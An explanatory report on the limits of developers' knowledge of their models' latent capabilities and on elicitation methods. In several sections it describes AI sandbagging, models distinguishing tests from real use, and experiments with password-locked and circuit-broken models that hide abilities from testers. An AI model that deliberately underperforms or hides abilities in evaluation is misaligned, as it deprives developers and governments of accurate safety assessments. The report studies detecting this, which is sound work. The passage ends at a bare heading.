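# What AI developers do not know about their own models, and how that limits warnings to governments

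## What a developer's report can tell a government

A small number of companies build the most capable AI models, which can find weaknesses in software and write malicious code. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also describes several developers adding safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon. Governments want to learn of such dangerous abilities before criminals or hostile states use them, and they rely largely on developers to tell them. How useful those reports are depends on how well developers know their own models.

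Governments already act on knowledge of this kind. In June 2026 OpenAI restricted the release of a new model at the request of the Trump administration, and hours later Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) called the vetting unprecedented. Some governments also run their own tests. According to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) exists to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe the leading models are, and has been building a testing team since November 2023. But an institute like this can only test models it knows about and can access, so the developer is usually still the first to test a model.

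### Four links, and three ways to get no warning

A warning about a capability reaches a government only if the model has the capability, the developer tests for it, the test brings it out, and the developer reports it.

Suppose a model can break into the control software of a water company, but the developer's testers only tried it on websites. The chain stops at the second link because nobody looked for the ability. Or suppose the testers did try control software, but gave the model only a few minutes and no tool for inspecting the program. The model fails, the testers record that it cannot do the task, and the chain stops at the third link. Or the model succeeds, and the company withholds the result because the launch is next week.

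A government may receive no warning about a dangerous capability because the developer never tested for it, tested for it but missed it, or found it and didn't report it. These cases look the same to the government, but a penalty for withholding information helps only in the third. Reporting laws also mostly address the third case, as do proposals for a clearing house that would collect reports of dangerous capabilities and pass them to the right agencies. This report is about the first two cases, in which the developer doesn't know that the capability exists.

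These categories overlap somewhat in practice. A developer that expects trouble from a bad result may choose to stay ignorant by not running the test. A developer that ran a weak test can sincerely but wrongly report that its model is harmless. This last case is probably the most awkward for a government, because the mistaken report looks the same as a correct one.

### How a model comes to have abilities that nobody put there

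A language model begins as a very large set of numbers, called weights, that contain nothing useful. In pre-training, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model and has it repeatedly predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given "she put the kettle on to make some", for example, the model might predict "tea". After a poor prediction, the training software adjusts the weights so that the next one will be slightly better. Bengio and colleagues say pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has learned a good deal about everyday objects, chemistry and computer code without being taught any of them as a subject.

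A base model given a question about a child's fever may well continue with three more questions, as a web forum would. In post-training, the next stage, the developer rewards useful answers and penalises bad ones until the model replies like an adviser. Developers alternate between this work and testing. Much of the testing uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that produce a score. Like a half-hour driving test on certain streets, a benchmark covers only some situations, and the developer has to infer how the model will perform in others.

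Most leading developers release a model by selling access to it while keeping the weights on their own machines. Others publish the weights, which they cannot later take back. In both cases, the company may have been using the model internally for some time before release.

Nobody writes down a list of a language model's abilities at any stage of its development. A programmer can open a payroll program and find the line that calculates the tax, but a language model's code only sets out how to learn and how to do the arithmetic. What the model learned is stored in its billions or trillions of weights. Any one behaviour is spread across a great many of them, so, as Bengio and colleagues explain, researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output. Techniques for examining a model's internals need major simplifying assumptions and can mislead. To learn whether a model can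 do a task, somebody therefore has to think of the task, give it to the model and observe the result.

Developers do have one number that they can take directly from pre-training, and it shows how little a good summary gives away about particular abilities. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay of November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes that developers compare models by log-perplexity, the average surprise of the model at the next token in text that it has not seen:

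$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, and a lower $L$ is better. On OpenAI's main internal dataset, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, started to solve open mathematical problems of a kind that staff had been giving their models for more than a year. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, the typical value of $p$ (the geometric mean) rose from about 37% to about 47% between GPT-3.5 and that model. A reader could not guess from those two percentages alone that the first belongs to a chatbot and the second to a model that does research mathematics. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear in advance that these abilities would appear at these levels.

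### Bringing an ability out

Here, a capability is a task that a model can complete, at some stated rate of success, when used in at least one way. A model has the capability even if ninety-nine ways of using it fail and only the hundredth works. A capability is latent if the methods tried so far have not brought it out. Elicitation is the work of getting a model's best performance, and the elicitation gap is the difference between a model's performance in a test and what the same model would achieve with better elicitation. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* says that without elicitation, testers risk underestimating what a model can do.

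The easiest way to improve a trained model's performance is to change the prompt, the text that the user types. A model asked to split a restaurant bill among seven people, two of whom skipped the wine, may get it wrong if told to answer at once but right if told to go step by step. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measures such improvements by their compute-equivalent gain: if a model trained with computing power $C$ plus the trick does as well as a plain model trained with $C'$, the gain is $C'/C$. It estimates a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks for step-by-step prompting, which requires no extra training. The models are old and the estimates rest on other people's published results, so Davidson, Denain and colleagues put little weight on any single figure. Still, a few words in the prompt once improved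 performance as much as a much larger training run would have. Developers have since built step-by-step reasoning into the models themselves.

A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop. Without one, a model asked to plan a weekend away writes a plausible itinerary from what it learned in training. With a web browser, a notepad and the chance to check its plan, it can find out that there is no Sunday train and start again. This takes more computation. One scaffold in the review, which let a model retry programming problems and learn from its mistakes, had a gain above 10 and cost about 80 times as much to run.

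Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on a small amount of data. In one case that Davidson and colleagues review, researchers fine-tuned a small model to use a calculator, a search engine and a calendar, using about 0.1% of the computing power of its original training. The small model then beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and arithmetic, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train. Across the techniques in the review, fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the computing power of the original training.

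The least familiar of these is the token budget, the amount of text that a model may read and write on one task before the test stops it. If the budget is too small, a failure does not show that the model lacks the ability. The Decoder, a news site, reports from AISI's research that an AI agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a human expert a minute, millions on an hour's task, and billions on a week's task. Published tests often stop well short of that. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) puts the typical limit at 16,000 output tokens for one medical benchmark and at a million tokens in total for a hard mathematics benchmark. It also found that 69% of the published test set-ups it surveyed did not state a token limit, so readers cannot tell whether a model lacked the ability or ran out of tokens. This is why AISI objects to reducing an agent's capability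 to a single score.

A larger token budget does not always help. In a joint testing exercise reported in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model had hit its token limit on about 81% of the hacking problems it failed, but raising the limit hardly improved its results because the model was using its tokens without making progress.

A test result therefore describes a model in a particular setup. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) expresses this as $A(\mathcal{M}, \pi; D, I, E, H, B)$, the expected success rate of model $\mathcal{M}$ under procedure $\pi$, given the tasks $D$, the information $I$ that the model can see, the environment $E$, the scaffold $H$ and the budget $B$. When a developer tells a ministry that its model solved 30% of a set of hacking tasks, the figure applies to that specific combination of model,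 procedure and conditions. The same weights may give a different number with another scaffold or budget.

### The claim and the reply

The strong form of the claim is that under any reporting rule, developers can report only what they know, and that they often miss latent capabilities in their models.

Its first half is nearly self-evident. A law could require a company to test more, and so learn more, but the report would still contain only what the tests found. So the dispute is over the second half, namely how often developers miss things and whether those things are dangerous or trivial.

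Some of the support comes from a developer, OpenAI, whose essay describes the whole craft as pre-training a model and then drawing out its latent capabilities with prompts, fine-tuning and other methods. GPT-4 could already make productive use of step-by-step reasoning before OpenAI's targeted work on that ability, which led to modern reasoning models. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities once log-perplexity falls to about 0.68–0.70, but he does not know which ones, and adds that "we may not be testing for them today". He is well placed to make this forecast, although he is also arguing for common limits on development, which gives him some reason to stress the unknown. According to Bengio and colleagues, tests could also miss a dangerous capability before release, because models have become better at telling a test from real use. Once a model is out, many people can afford to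 improve it, and Davidson and colleagues warned in 2023 that these people might do so in ways that nobody anticipated.

The main reply is that developers still know far more about their models than anyone else, and have given warnings that proved useful. They know what data went into a model, what went wrong during training and how it performed on internal tests. Bengio and colleagues note that much of this information is never shared outside the company. Developers also have stronger models than the public does. Outsiders testing a closed model are normally limited to the access the company allows, while the company can fine-tune the model, remove its refusals and run it for as long as it likes.

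Developers also give real warnings, as Anthropic did in 2026 about its model Claude Mythos Preview. In November it delayed the release of its newest model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, and urged federal pauses in AI training, as Johnson reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). OpenAI published its perplexity figures although they show competitors where it stands, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), thanked the company for accepting a real disadvantage. The developers that introduced safeguards in 2025 had not shown that their models could help to make a weapon, but acted because they had failed to rule it out. A developer can therefore warn about a gap in its knowledge, provided it is aware of the gap.

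One news report fits both views. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen unnamed sources as saying that the two companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. She writes that recent breakthroughs have shocked researchers. If so, the people closest to the models did not expect these abilities, but they found them before release, when a warning is most useful.

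The strongest evidence for the claim would be cases in which a developer tested for an ability, reported that the model lacked it, and an outsider then got it out of the same model by ordinary means. It has to be the same model, because success with a newer version would show only that models had improved. The gap also has to be large. Better elicitation that moves a score from 40% to 45% would hardly change what a government does, but a move from almost nothing to most of the tasks would. The reply would be supported by dated warnings that outside testers later confirmed, and by missed abilities that the developer itself caught within days or weeks. Experiments in which researchers hide an ability on purpose could support either side, depending on whether testers who do not know how it was hidden can recover it with little effort.

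Counting cases alone cannot show how reliable developers' reports are. A missed capability is not counted until somebody finds it, so the number of known misses is a minimum. Successful warnings make the news, but when a developer tests properly and correctly finds nothing, the case is counted as neither a miss nor a successful warning.

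## Why a test can show an ability but rarely its absence

When a model completes a task in a test, the testers know it can do the task, but when it fails, they know only that it failed with the methods they tried.

To put this exactly, let $U$ be the set of all ways of using a model $M$ on a task $t$, with every prompt, scaffold, token budget and small fine-tune. Let $s(M,t,u)$ be the success rate when somebody uses the model in way $u$. The model's capability is the best of these rates, but testers who try $k$ ways see only the best of those $k$:

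$$C(M,t)=\max_{u\in U}s(M,t,u)\;\ge\;\max_{u\in\{u_1,\dots,u_k\}}s(M,t,u)$$

Testing a model in another way can raise the best score so far or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it. The best score is therefore a lower bound on the model's ability. Suppose ten different prompts get a model to find at most 12% of the flaws in a set of programs, and an eleventh set-up, which includes a debugger, gets it to 60%. The model could have found 60% all along, and a twelfth set-up might get it to 80%. Unless the best score is 100%, the results alone cannot show that it is the maximum.

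The set $U$ has to be limited, because enough further training would teach a model almost anything, so the only fine-tunes it includes are small ones. A government worried about misuse can limit $U$ further, to methods the likely attackers could afford.

Even the lower bound holds only if the success was genuine. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, points out that a single copy of a benchmark in the training text can inflate a model's score, because the model may remember the answers.

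### Three hundred failures

Chance is a further problem, even when the testers stick to one way of using the model. Suppose they let it attack a practice server 300 times, independently and under the same conditions, and it fails every time. If its true success rate is $p$, a run of $n$ failures has probability $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still produce such a run 5% of the time is given by

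$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

because $\ln 0.05\approx -3$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With $n=300$ it gives about 1%, so 300 straight failures do not rule out a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts. An attacker who runs such a model 100 times gets in at least once with probability $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

How much a 1% success rate matters depends on the task. A hacker's program can try repeatedly for hours and detect immediately when it has got in. Somebody growing bacteria from a model's instructions may wait weeks for a result and then not know which step went wrong. Testers would therefore want to rule out success rates well below 1% for hacking. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts, all of them failures, and each attempt at an hour-long task can use millions of tokens.

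*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) showed how a small test can make a weak ability look like no ability. The smaller models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family had appeared unable to do certain sums. When tested on many more sums, every model did better than chance.

The rule of three also bounds the success rate only under the conditions tested, so three hundred failures without a debugger put no limit on the success rate with one. Testers who want an upper bound on the capability itself need a separate argument for it.

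### What an inability argument needs

A developer that calls a model safe because it cannot do the harmful task is making an inability argument, which requires an upper bound on the model's ability. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) say that more testing cannot establish this bound as long as testers only observe behaviour. Nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have brought out a model's best performance. Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (flaws that let a program write past the memory set aside for it) in a benchmark. With a new scaffold from Google's Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in one attempt and all of them when given several attempts.

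A model may also gain a missing skill from its prompt. One that only partly understands each step of an attack might complete the attack once someone pastes in the right manual. Barnett and Thiergart add that testers can overlook a whole kind of ability. They imagine a language model that has also learned from genetic data and identifies biological threats that no human expert had thought to test for.

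Developers often hope that a weaker, precursor ability will appear before a dangerous one and give them time to prepare. That works if the precursor appears well before the dangerous ability and somebody tests in between. But the gap between them may be shorter than the time between tests, or both may appear together, for example because a new elicitation method improves both.

Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests can, in principle, put an upper bound on how people could misuse a model, provided the testers are better than the attackers at finding its dangerous abilities. A developer can give testers an advantage by providing a version without refusals and letting them fine-tune it. This should be enough against amateurs, but it may not be enough against a state, whose skills are partly secret. The advantage also mostly disappears if the developer publishes the weights or somebody steals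 them. In 2024 the two researchers judged it extremely likely that the tests then in use were missing important abilities, but they did not measure how often this happened.

Their "cannot" is a little too strong if it means that a failed test is worthless. If a skilled, well-funded team fails to elicit an ability, that is better evidence of its absence than if one person fails after an afternoon of trying. But the result still depends on the team as well as the model. Engineers can calculate a bridge's maximum load from the properties of steel, but nobody has a comparable theory for language models. Barez and colleagues argue that researchers would have to study a model's internals to verify that a capability is absent, because behavioural tests can only confirm that one is present. They also warn that existing methods for studying internals can miss much of the model's computation.

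Redwood Research's blog post *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats the upper bound as a messy empirical question. In its account, the developer first picks a measure of risk, such as the number of hidden weaknesses that a model adds to the company's code each month. It then designs a similar but safer task, gets the best performance it can out of the model, and uses the result to estimate how high the real risk could be. To avoid underestimating the risk, the developer replaces whoever it does not trust with a stand-in that is at least as dangerous.

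When the danger comes from people, a team of testers stands in for the attackers, and comparing the two groups is fairly simple. A hundred full-time contractors probably outnumber all the lone terrorists who might use the model, and are probably more skilled. But their tests cover only today's attackers using today's scaffolds, and no team can stand in for every AI researcher who might publish a better method next year. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can repeat the tests as methods improve and restrict the model if the results get worse.

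A harder problem is that the model itself may perform worse in a test than in real use. It might do so on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Redwood Research considers two ways to get around this.

One way to check whether a model is underperforming on a test is to prompt a helpful-only version, which the developer has trained to follow every instruction. To rely on this check, the developer must list the reasons why the model might underperform, and show that helpful-only training removes most of them and that the rest are unlikely. A general reluctance to do harm should be easy to remove, because it would show up on any dangerous task included in the training. But a model that underperforms only on a few especially important tasks might never do so during training, so the training would leave the habit in place.

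A developer could still argue that sandbagging is unlikely because the model cannot work out how to do it, or because its scores fit the trend from earlier models and it fails hard questions more often than easy ones. The post's author did not think that the models of the time could underperform so selectively. That is harder to assume now that models are better at telling a test from real use, a problem that Barez and colleagues count among the basic limits of behavioural testing.

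The other method is capability-specific fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model on examples of the dangerous task and then tests it on similar ones. This works if the model underperforms on the training examples too, if the training penalises it for doing so, and if the penalty actually changes its behaviour. Each condition can fail:

- **Too few examples.** A developer with ten dangerous tasks might train on five and test on the other five. If the model holds back only on a task in the test half, such as secretly cooperating with another model, the training never corrects it.
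- **Poor examples.** Human demonstrations can teach a model to work like a human when it would do better working in its own way. In one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did.
- **Missed strategies.** In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards a model for its successful attempts. A model that avoids its best strategies never earns a reward for them, so the training does not strengthen them. Humans can often get round this by telling it which strategy to try.

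Several of these failures can happen without any scheming by the model. The post's author was more worried about such "boring failures" than about a model that cleverly interferes with its own training. Developers can check a method by training a model to hide an ability and seeing whether the method recovers it, but only with abilities they have already seen.

An argument that a model lacks an ability is therefore most convincing when the model is closed, the way it is used is fixed, and attackers have few resources. The argument weakens as attackers gain skill or time, and few developers can say much about what a model might do with methods nobody has invented yet.

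### Smooth averages and sudden skills

Researchers at Anthropic gave an influential reason to doubt that developers can avoid some of this trouble by predicting a model's abilities before they build it. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reported that a model's average error in predicting text falls very regularly as developers increase its size, data and computing power, but that particular skills improve much less regularly. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion weights got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, while a version with 13 billion got 8% and the one with 175 billion got 80%.

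Both patterns can be true at once because any one task makes up only a tiny part of what a model does. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a given day than for a season. They conclude that even after training, a model's creators may be unaware of most of its capabilities. In the same year, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined "emergent" abilities as those absent in smaller models and present in larger ones.

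A year later, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) turned this into a policy argument in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They called it the unexpected capabilities problem, meaning that dangerous abilities can appear without warning and go unnoticed, during development or after release. Nobody can test for everything a general model might do, and users kept finding prompts that improved models beyond what their developers expected. The group, which included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, also quoted Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that a company has to deploy a model "to a million people" before it discovers some of the model's abilities.

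Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the sudden jumps came largely from the way researchers marked the answers. Suppose that a sum has a five-digit answer and the marker gives credit only if all five digits are right. If the model gets each digit right with probability $p$, and the digits are roughly independent, it gets the sum right with probability $p^5$. Steady progress on single digits then looks like a leap:

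| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all five right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1% | 3.0 |
| 60% | 8% | 2.0 |
| 80% | 33% | 1.0 |
| 95% | 77% | 0.25 |

When Schaeffer and his colleagues re-marked the GPT-3 models' answers by counting how many digits were wrong, most of the suddenness disappeared. They also found that more than 92% of the reports of emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, used one of two all-or-nothing ways of marking. They even produced "emergent" abilities in simple image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough measure. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, his university's institute for AI research, that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities of this kind.

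Anderljung and colleagues objected on practical grounds that all-or-nothing results are often what matters, since a car either crashes or does not. A developer also has to know beforehand which gradual measure will predict the result. If a model multiplies where it should have divided, its answer could be scored as nearly right because only one step was wrong, or as badly wrong because the number is far off.

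Later researchers found that some jumps remain even with gradual measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two multiple-choice exams throughout their training. Performance rose sharply once the average prediction error fell below a certain level, whether the researchers counted right answers or measured the probability that the model gave to them. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports that several gradual measures changed abruptly at the same time.

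In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small models of different sizes on addition. Models of the same size differed only in the random numbers that set their starting weights and the order of their data. At many sizes, some models learned to add numbers longer than those in their training and others failed, with few in between. The chance of success rose gradually with size. A researcher who trains only one model at each size can therefore see a sudden jump in ability even when the chance of success is rising slowly.

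Zhao and colleagues found a similar split when they partly scrambled a small language model 80 times, retrained each copy and gave it a multiple-choice exam. One group of copies scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format, while the rest scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The split remained when the researchers used a gradual measure. As the first group shows, a score near zero can result from the format of the answers and be weak evidence of what the model knows.

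*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct look at a jump in ability. The researchers examined copies of small models saved at different points in training. On simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. The jump happened at different times in different runs, and on average earlier in larger models. It coincided with changes in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words a model draws on. When the researchers transferred the new attention patterns into the copy saved just before the jump, that copy could also do most of the task.

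How tests are marked explains many of the reported jumps in ability, but not all of them. The best evidence for real jumps comes from small models and simple tasks, because nobody can afford to train a leading model hundreds of times. A complex ability such as breaking into a company's network combines many skills, so jumps in the individual skills may partly average out.

Developers can learn from Schaeffer and colleagues to record partial success. A model that completes four of the five steps of an attack deserves attention even though it scores zero on the whole task. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends this kind of scoring, along with varying prompts and examining easy and hard tasks separately. But the dispute is mainly about predicting the abilities of larger models from smaller ones. Even if every ability grew smoothly, a developer could still underestimate a finished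 model by testing it badly.

### Abilities that developers train for

A sceptic might say that this underrates how well developers know their own models. Developers spend a great deal of money training them to write code, answer customers and do research, and they measure the results closely because they sell the models.

This is a good reply for the abilities that developers sell. It also applies to some dangerous abilities, since a model that is good at finding bugs for a programmer is likely to be good at finding them for an attacker. Redwood Research similarly argues that a model sandbagging its research ability in general would have to withstand the efforts of many engineers trying to improve that ability.

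The reply is weaker for abilities that nobody sells. No company advertises help with nerve agents, so sales figures and customer complaints will not reveal whether a model is good at it. Models also gain some abilities that nobody trained them for. In one harmless case, Ganguli and colleagues were surprised to find that general language models could make simple product or film recommendations with very little relevant training data, and that larger models did it better.

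Even a model that is already on sale can do more than the company selling it realises. GPT-3 was already a commercial product when users discovered step-by-step prompting. A game company fine-tuned GPT-3 only to play a fantasy storyteller, but players found prompts that let them discuss any subject with it, which in effect gave them nearly all of the model's uses.

Both cases are old, and developers now train models directly for reasoning and tool use, which has probably closed some of the easiest gaps. But a developer who knows that a model is good at programming still doesn't know whether it can break into a particular control system, or how much another week of work on the scaffold would improve it.

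### What silence is worth

An example with invented numbers can show how much a government should relax when a developer reports nothing. Suppose that a new model has a 10% chance of having some dangerous capability. If it does, there is an 80% chance that the developer tests for it, a 60% chance that a test reveals it, and a 95% chance that the developer reports what it found. Suppose also that developers never report a capability that a model lacks.

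Imagine 1,000 such models. A hundred have the capability, and developers test 80 of those for it. They find it in 48 and report about 46, so about 54 dangerous models produce no report. The 900 harmless models produce no report either. After silence, the probability that a model is dangerous is therefore

$$\frac{0.10\,(1-0.8\times0.6\times0.95)}{0.10\,(1-0.8\times0.6\times0.95)+0.90}=\frac{0.0544}{0.9544}\approx5.7\%$$

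When a developer gives no warning, the chance that its model is dangerous falls only from 10% to 5.7%. Of the 54 dangerous models whose developers gave no warning, 20 were not tested and 32 passed a test that should have caught them. Developers knew of the danger and did not report it in only two or three cases.

This is why perfect reporting hardly helps here and lowers the probability after silence only to 5.5%. If the chance that a test brings out the capability rises from 60% to 90% and everything else stays as before, the probability after silence falls to 3.4%. Getting it below 1% would require the product of the three chances to exceed about 91%, or roughly 97% for each.

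The result depends on assuming that developers are mostly honest. If they reported only half of what they found, the probability after silence would be 7.8%, and perfect reporting would make a bigger difference. The 60% for elicitation is the least certain number, because developers do not normally learn how often their tests miss something.

Silence from several developers may add less evidence than it seems to. Suppose three companies have similar models, and either all three models have the capability or none does. If the companies test and report independently, silence from all three lowers the probability that the models have the capability to about 1.8%. But the companies may use the same benchmarks, scaffolds and ideas about what to look for. In the extreme case, they all run the same test, so either they all find the capability or they all miss it. Silence from all three then lowers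 the probability only to about 5.5%, the same as silence from one company that reports everything it finds.

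## Experiments with deliberately hidden abilities

To learn how often its tests miss an ability, a developer would need a model whose abilities somebody already knew. Researchers can make one. They train a model to hide something that it can do, check that the ability is still there, and then try to bring it back with methods that an ordinary tester could use. Because they know the model's full score, they can work out what share of the hidden ability a method recovers:

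$$R=\frac{s_{\text{after}}-s_{\text{hidden}}}{s_{\text{full}}-s_{\text{hidden}}}$$

Suppose a model solves 45% of a set of problems at its best but only 5% while it hides the ability. A method that raises the score to 35% recovers 30 of the 40 missing points, so $R$ is 75%. Nobody knows $s_{\text{full}}$ for an ordinary model, so a tester cannot calculate $R$.

### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) hid models' abilities behind a password. They did this because they knew of only a few natural cases in which testers had missed an ability, too few for a systematic study.

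Each of their training examples pairs a problem $x$ with an answer $y$. If the problem comes with the password, a strong model ($\pi_{\text{strong}}$) wrote the answer. If it comes without, a much weaker model ($\pi_{\text{weak}}$) did:

$$D=\{(x,y): y\sim\pi_{\text{weak}}(x)\}\;\cup\;\{(\text{pwd}+x+\text{pwd},\,y): y\sim\pi_{\text{strong}}(x)\}$$

After this training, the model does well when the password is in the prompt and imitates the weak model otherwise. On mathematics problems, one locked model got about 45% right with the password and about 3% without it. A tester without the password would probably have judged it a poor model.

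The team password-locked models of about seven billion weights on four realistic tasks. They then fine-tuned them, without using the password, on good answers to some of the problems. GPT-4 had written most of these answers.

| Task | Problems | Locked model | Good examples needed to recover most of the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | often one |
| Mathematics | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | often one |
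| Explaining what is wrong with a piece of code | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | a few, but a large gap remained |
| Multiple-choice exam | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | a few hundred |

On the three tasks with long answers, 512 examples were not much better than four. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that the exam needed more examples because a single-letter answer contains much less information than a whole program. The gap on the code explanations probably arose because the testers had only reference explanations to train on. The strong model had learned that task by reinforcement learning, which worked better than copying reference explanations.

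Prompting did far worse than fine-tuning. Giving the model worked examples did not help, nor did simple tricks for getting around refusals. Only prompts that contained something very close to the password raised the score.

A tester may not know which ability is hidden, so the team also tried fine-tuning on one topic and testing on the others. In mathematics, 512 examples from a single topic or difficulty level worked about as well as examples from all of them. For a model locked on both code and mathematics, examples of one also helped to unlock the other. The effect usually held even when each topic had its own password, although on the exam it depended on the subject. This could help testers, who may be able to demonstrate easy versions of a task but not hard ones. However, examples from a subject that had not been involved in the locking were not very effective, which suggests that testers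 need examples fairly closely related to the hidden ability.

### When nobody can supply good examples

Most of these results depend on having correct answers to train on. Correct answers are easy to get for school mathematics problems, but may be impossible to get for tasks that the model does better than any person, or for dangerous tasks that few people have ever done.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested this by replacing the good answers with those of Llama 7B, an older and weaker model. The locked models scored higher than Llama 7B but below their full scores, often far below, and more examples did not close the gap. The team pointed out that Anthropic had tested its Claude 3 model for weapons and hacking abilities similarly, by fine-tuning it on examples from an earlier version of Claude. A poor result in such a test may be partly due to the quality of the examples.

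A model can still learn something from a worse teacher. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from the much smaller GPT-2, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-2. They suspected that training made concepts from pre-training more prominent, and so brought out knowledge that GPT-4 already had. This gives testers some hope when human examples are mediocre, but a model that outperforms its teacher may still perform well below its best.

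Reinforcement learning is the other method that doesn't need good examples. It needs only a person or program that can tell right answers from wrong ones. Greenblatt and colleagues used a version they call expert iteration. In each round, the model attempts 640 problems, and the researchers fine-tune it on the best 64 answers before the next round. They ran 50 rounds, or 32,000 attempts. This recovered most of the hidden ability to write and explain code, as did a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

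Reinforcement learning worked less well on mathematics, because the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, a small model that is very bad at it. A tester can reward a model for succeeding only if it sometimes succeeds. At a success rate of 3%, for example, 640 attempts yield about 19 correct answers, so even the best 64 would be mostly wrong. When the researchers locked a model to produce random text, reinforcement learning recovered none of the hidden ability.

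The starting point also matters for ordinary models. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports experiments with a small Llama model under poor conditions, such as very little training data or rewards based on a majority vote. Reinforcement learning on the base model failed in most of these conditions. It produced modest gains in two after the researchers first fine-tuned the model on written-out reasoning, and much larger gains when they also gave it extra pre-training on material close to the subject. That pre-training may have taught the model new skills as well as exposing old ones. Even so, a developer that tries reinforcement learning once and sees no improvement can't safely conclude that the ability isn't there.

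Grading the answers can also be a serious obstacle. A computer can easily check 32,000 programs, but nobody can carry out 32,000 laboratory procedures to see whether they work. Reinforcement learning is therefore a much better test for hidden hacking abilities than for hidden biology abilities.

### A harder lock

A password lock made by ordinary fine-tuning might be easy to break, so in *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) built a stronger one and compared more ways of unlocking it. They call their locked models "model organisms", after the mice used in place of people in medical research.

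The tougher lock uses a technique called circuit breaking. According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), a model with an ordinary password lock is trained only to give different output when the password is missing, while circuit breaking also changes the model's internal representations.

Hofstätter and colleagues tried several methods on multiple-choice questions related to weapons of mass destruction and on programming problems. They gave the models solved examples, or wrote the first words of the models' answers for them (prefilling). They also tried activation steering, which adjusts the numbers a model computes as it runs, without changing its weights. Finally, they trained the models further, either on the task itself or to stop them from refusing requests.

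On the weapons questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both kinds of locked model, and combining several methods helped, but activation steering failed. On the programming problems, only fine-tuning recovered the ability in the circuit-broken models. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever testers can use it.

The difference between the two tasks matters because multiple-choice questions are a common way to test what a model knows and cost little to run. A developer whose prompts brought out the full hidden ability on such questions could easily trust the same prompts on a programming task and miss the ability entirely.

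The two sets of experiments also gave different results for prompting. It failed almost completely against the locks of Greenblatt and colleagues, but worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions for Hofstätter and colleagues. This may be partly because Greenblatt's team had trained its exam model to resist a prompt containing a solved example. But solved examples did not help on mathematics either, where the team had not trained for resistance. As Greenblatt and colleagues point out, a recovery rate depends on the lock as well as the method. So nobody can use a figure from these experiments as the chance that a real test will reveal a real ability.

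The ranking of the methods does carry over fairly well. Fine-tuning did best in both studies, and it is also the method outside testers are least likely to have.

The 2026 work on attention heads, the separate units of a model's attention mechanism, compares the locked model's internal activity with and without a prefilled answer, and uses the difference to identify heads that may be suppressing the ability. By design, the method does not use the password, since a tester who knew it would not need to elicit the ability. But prefilling must first recover at least part of the ability, so the comparison may reveal little on tasks like the programming problems, where prefilling failed against circuit breaking.

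### How small a change is enough

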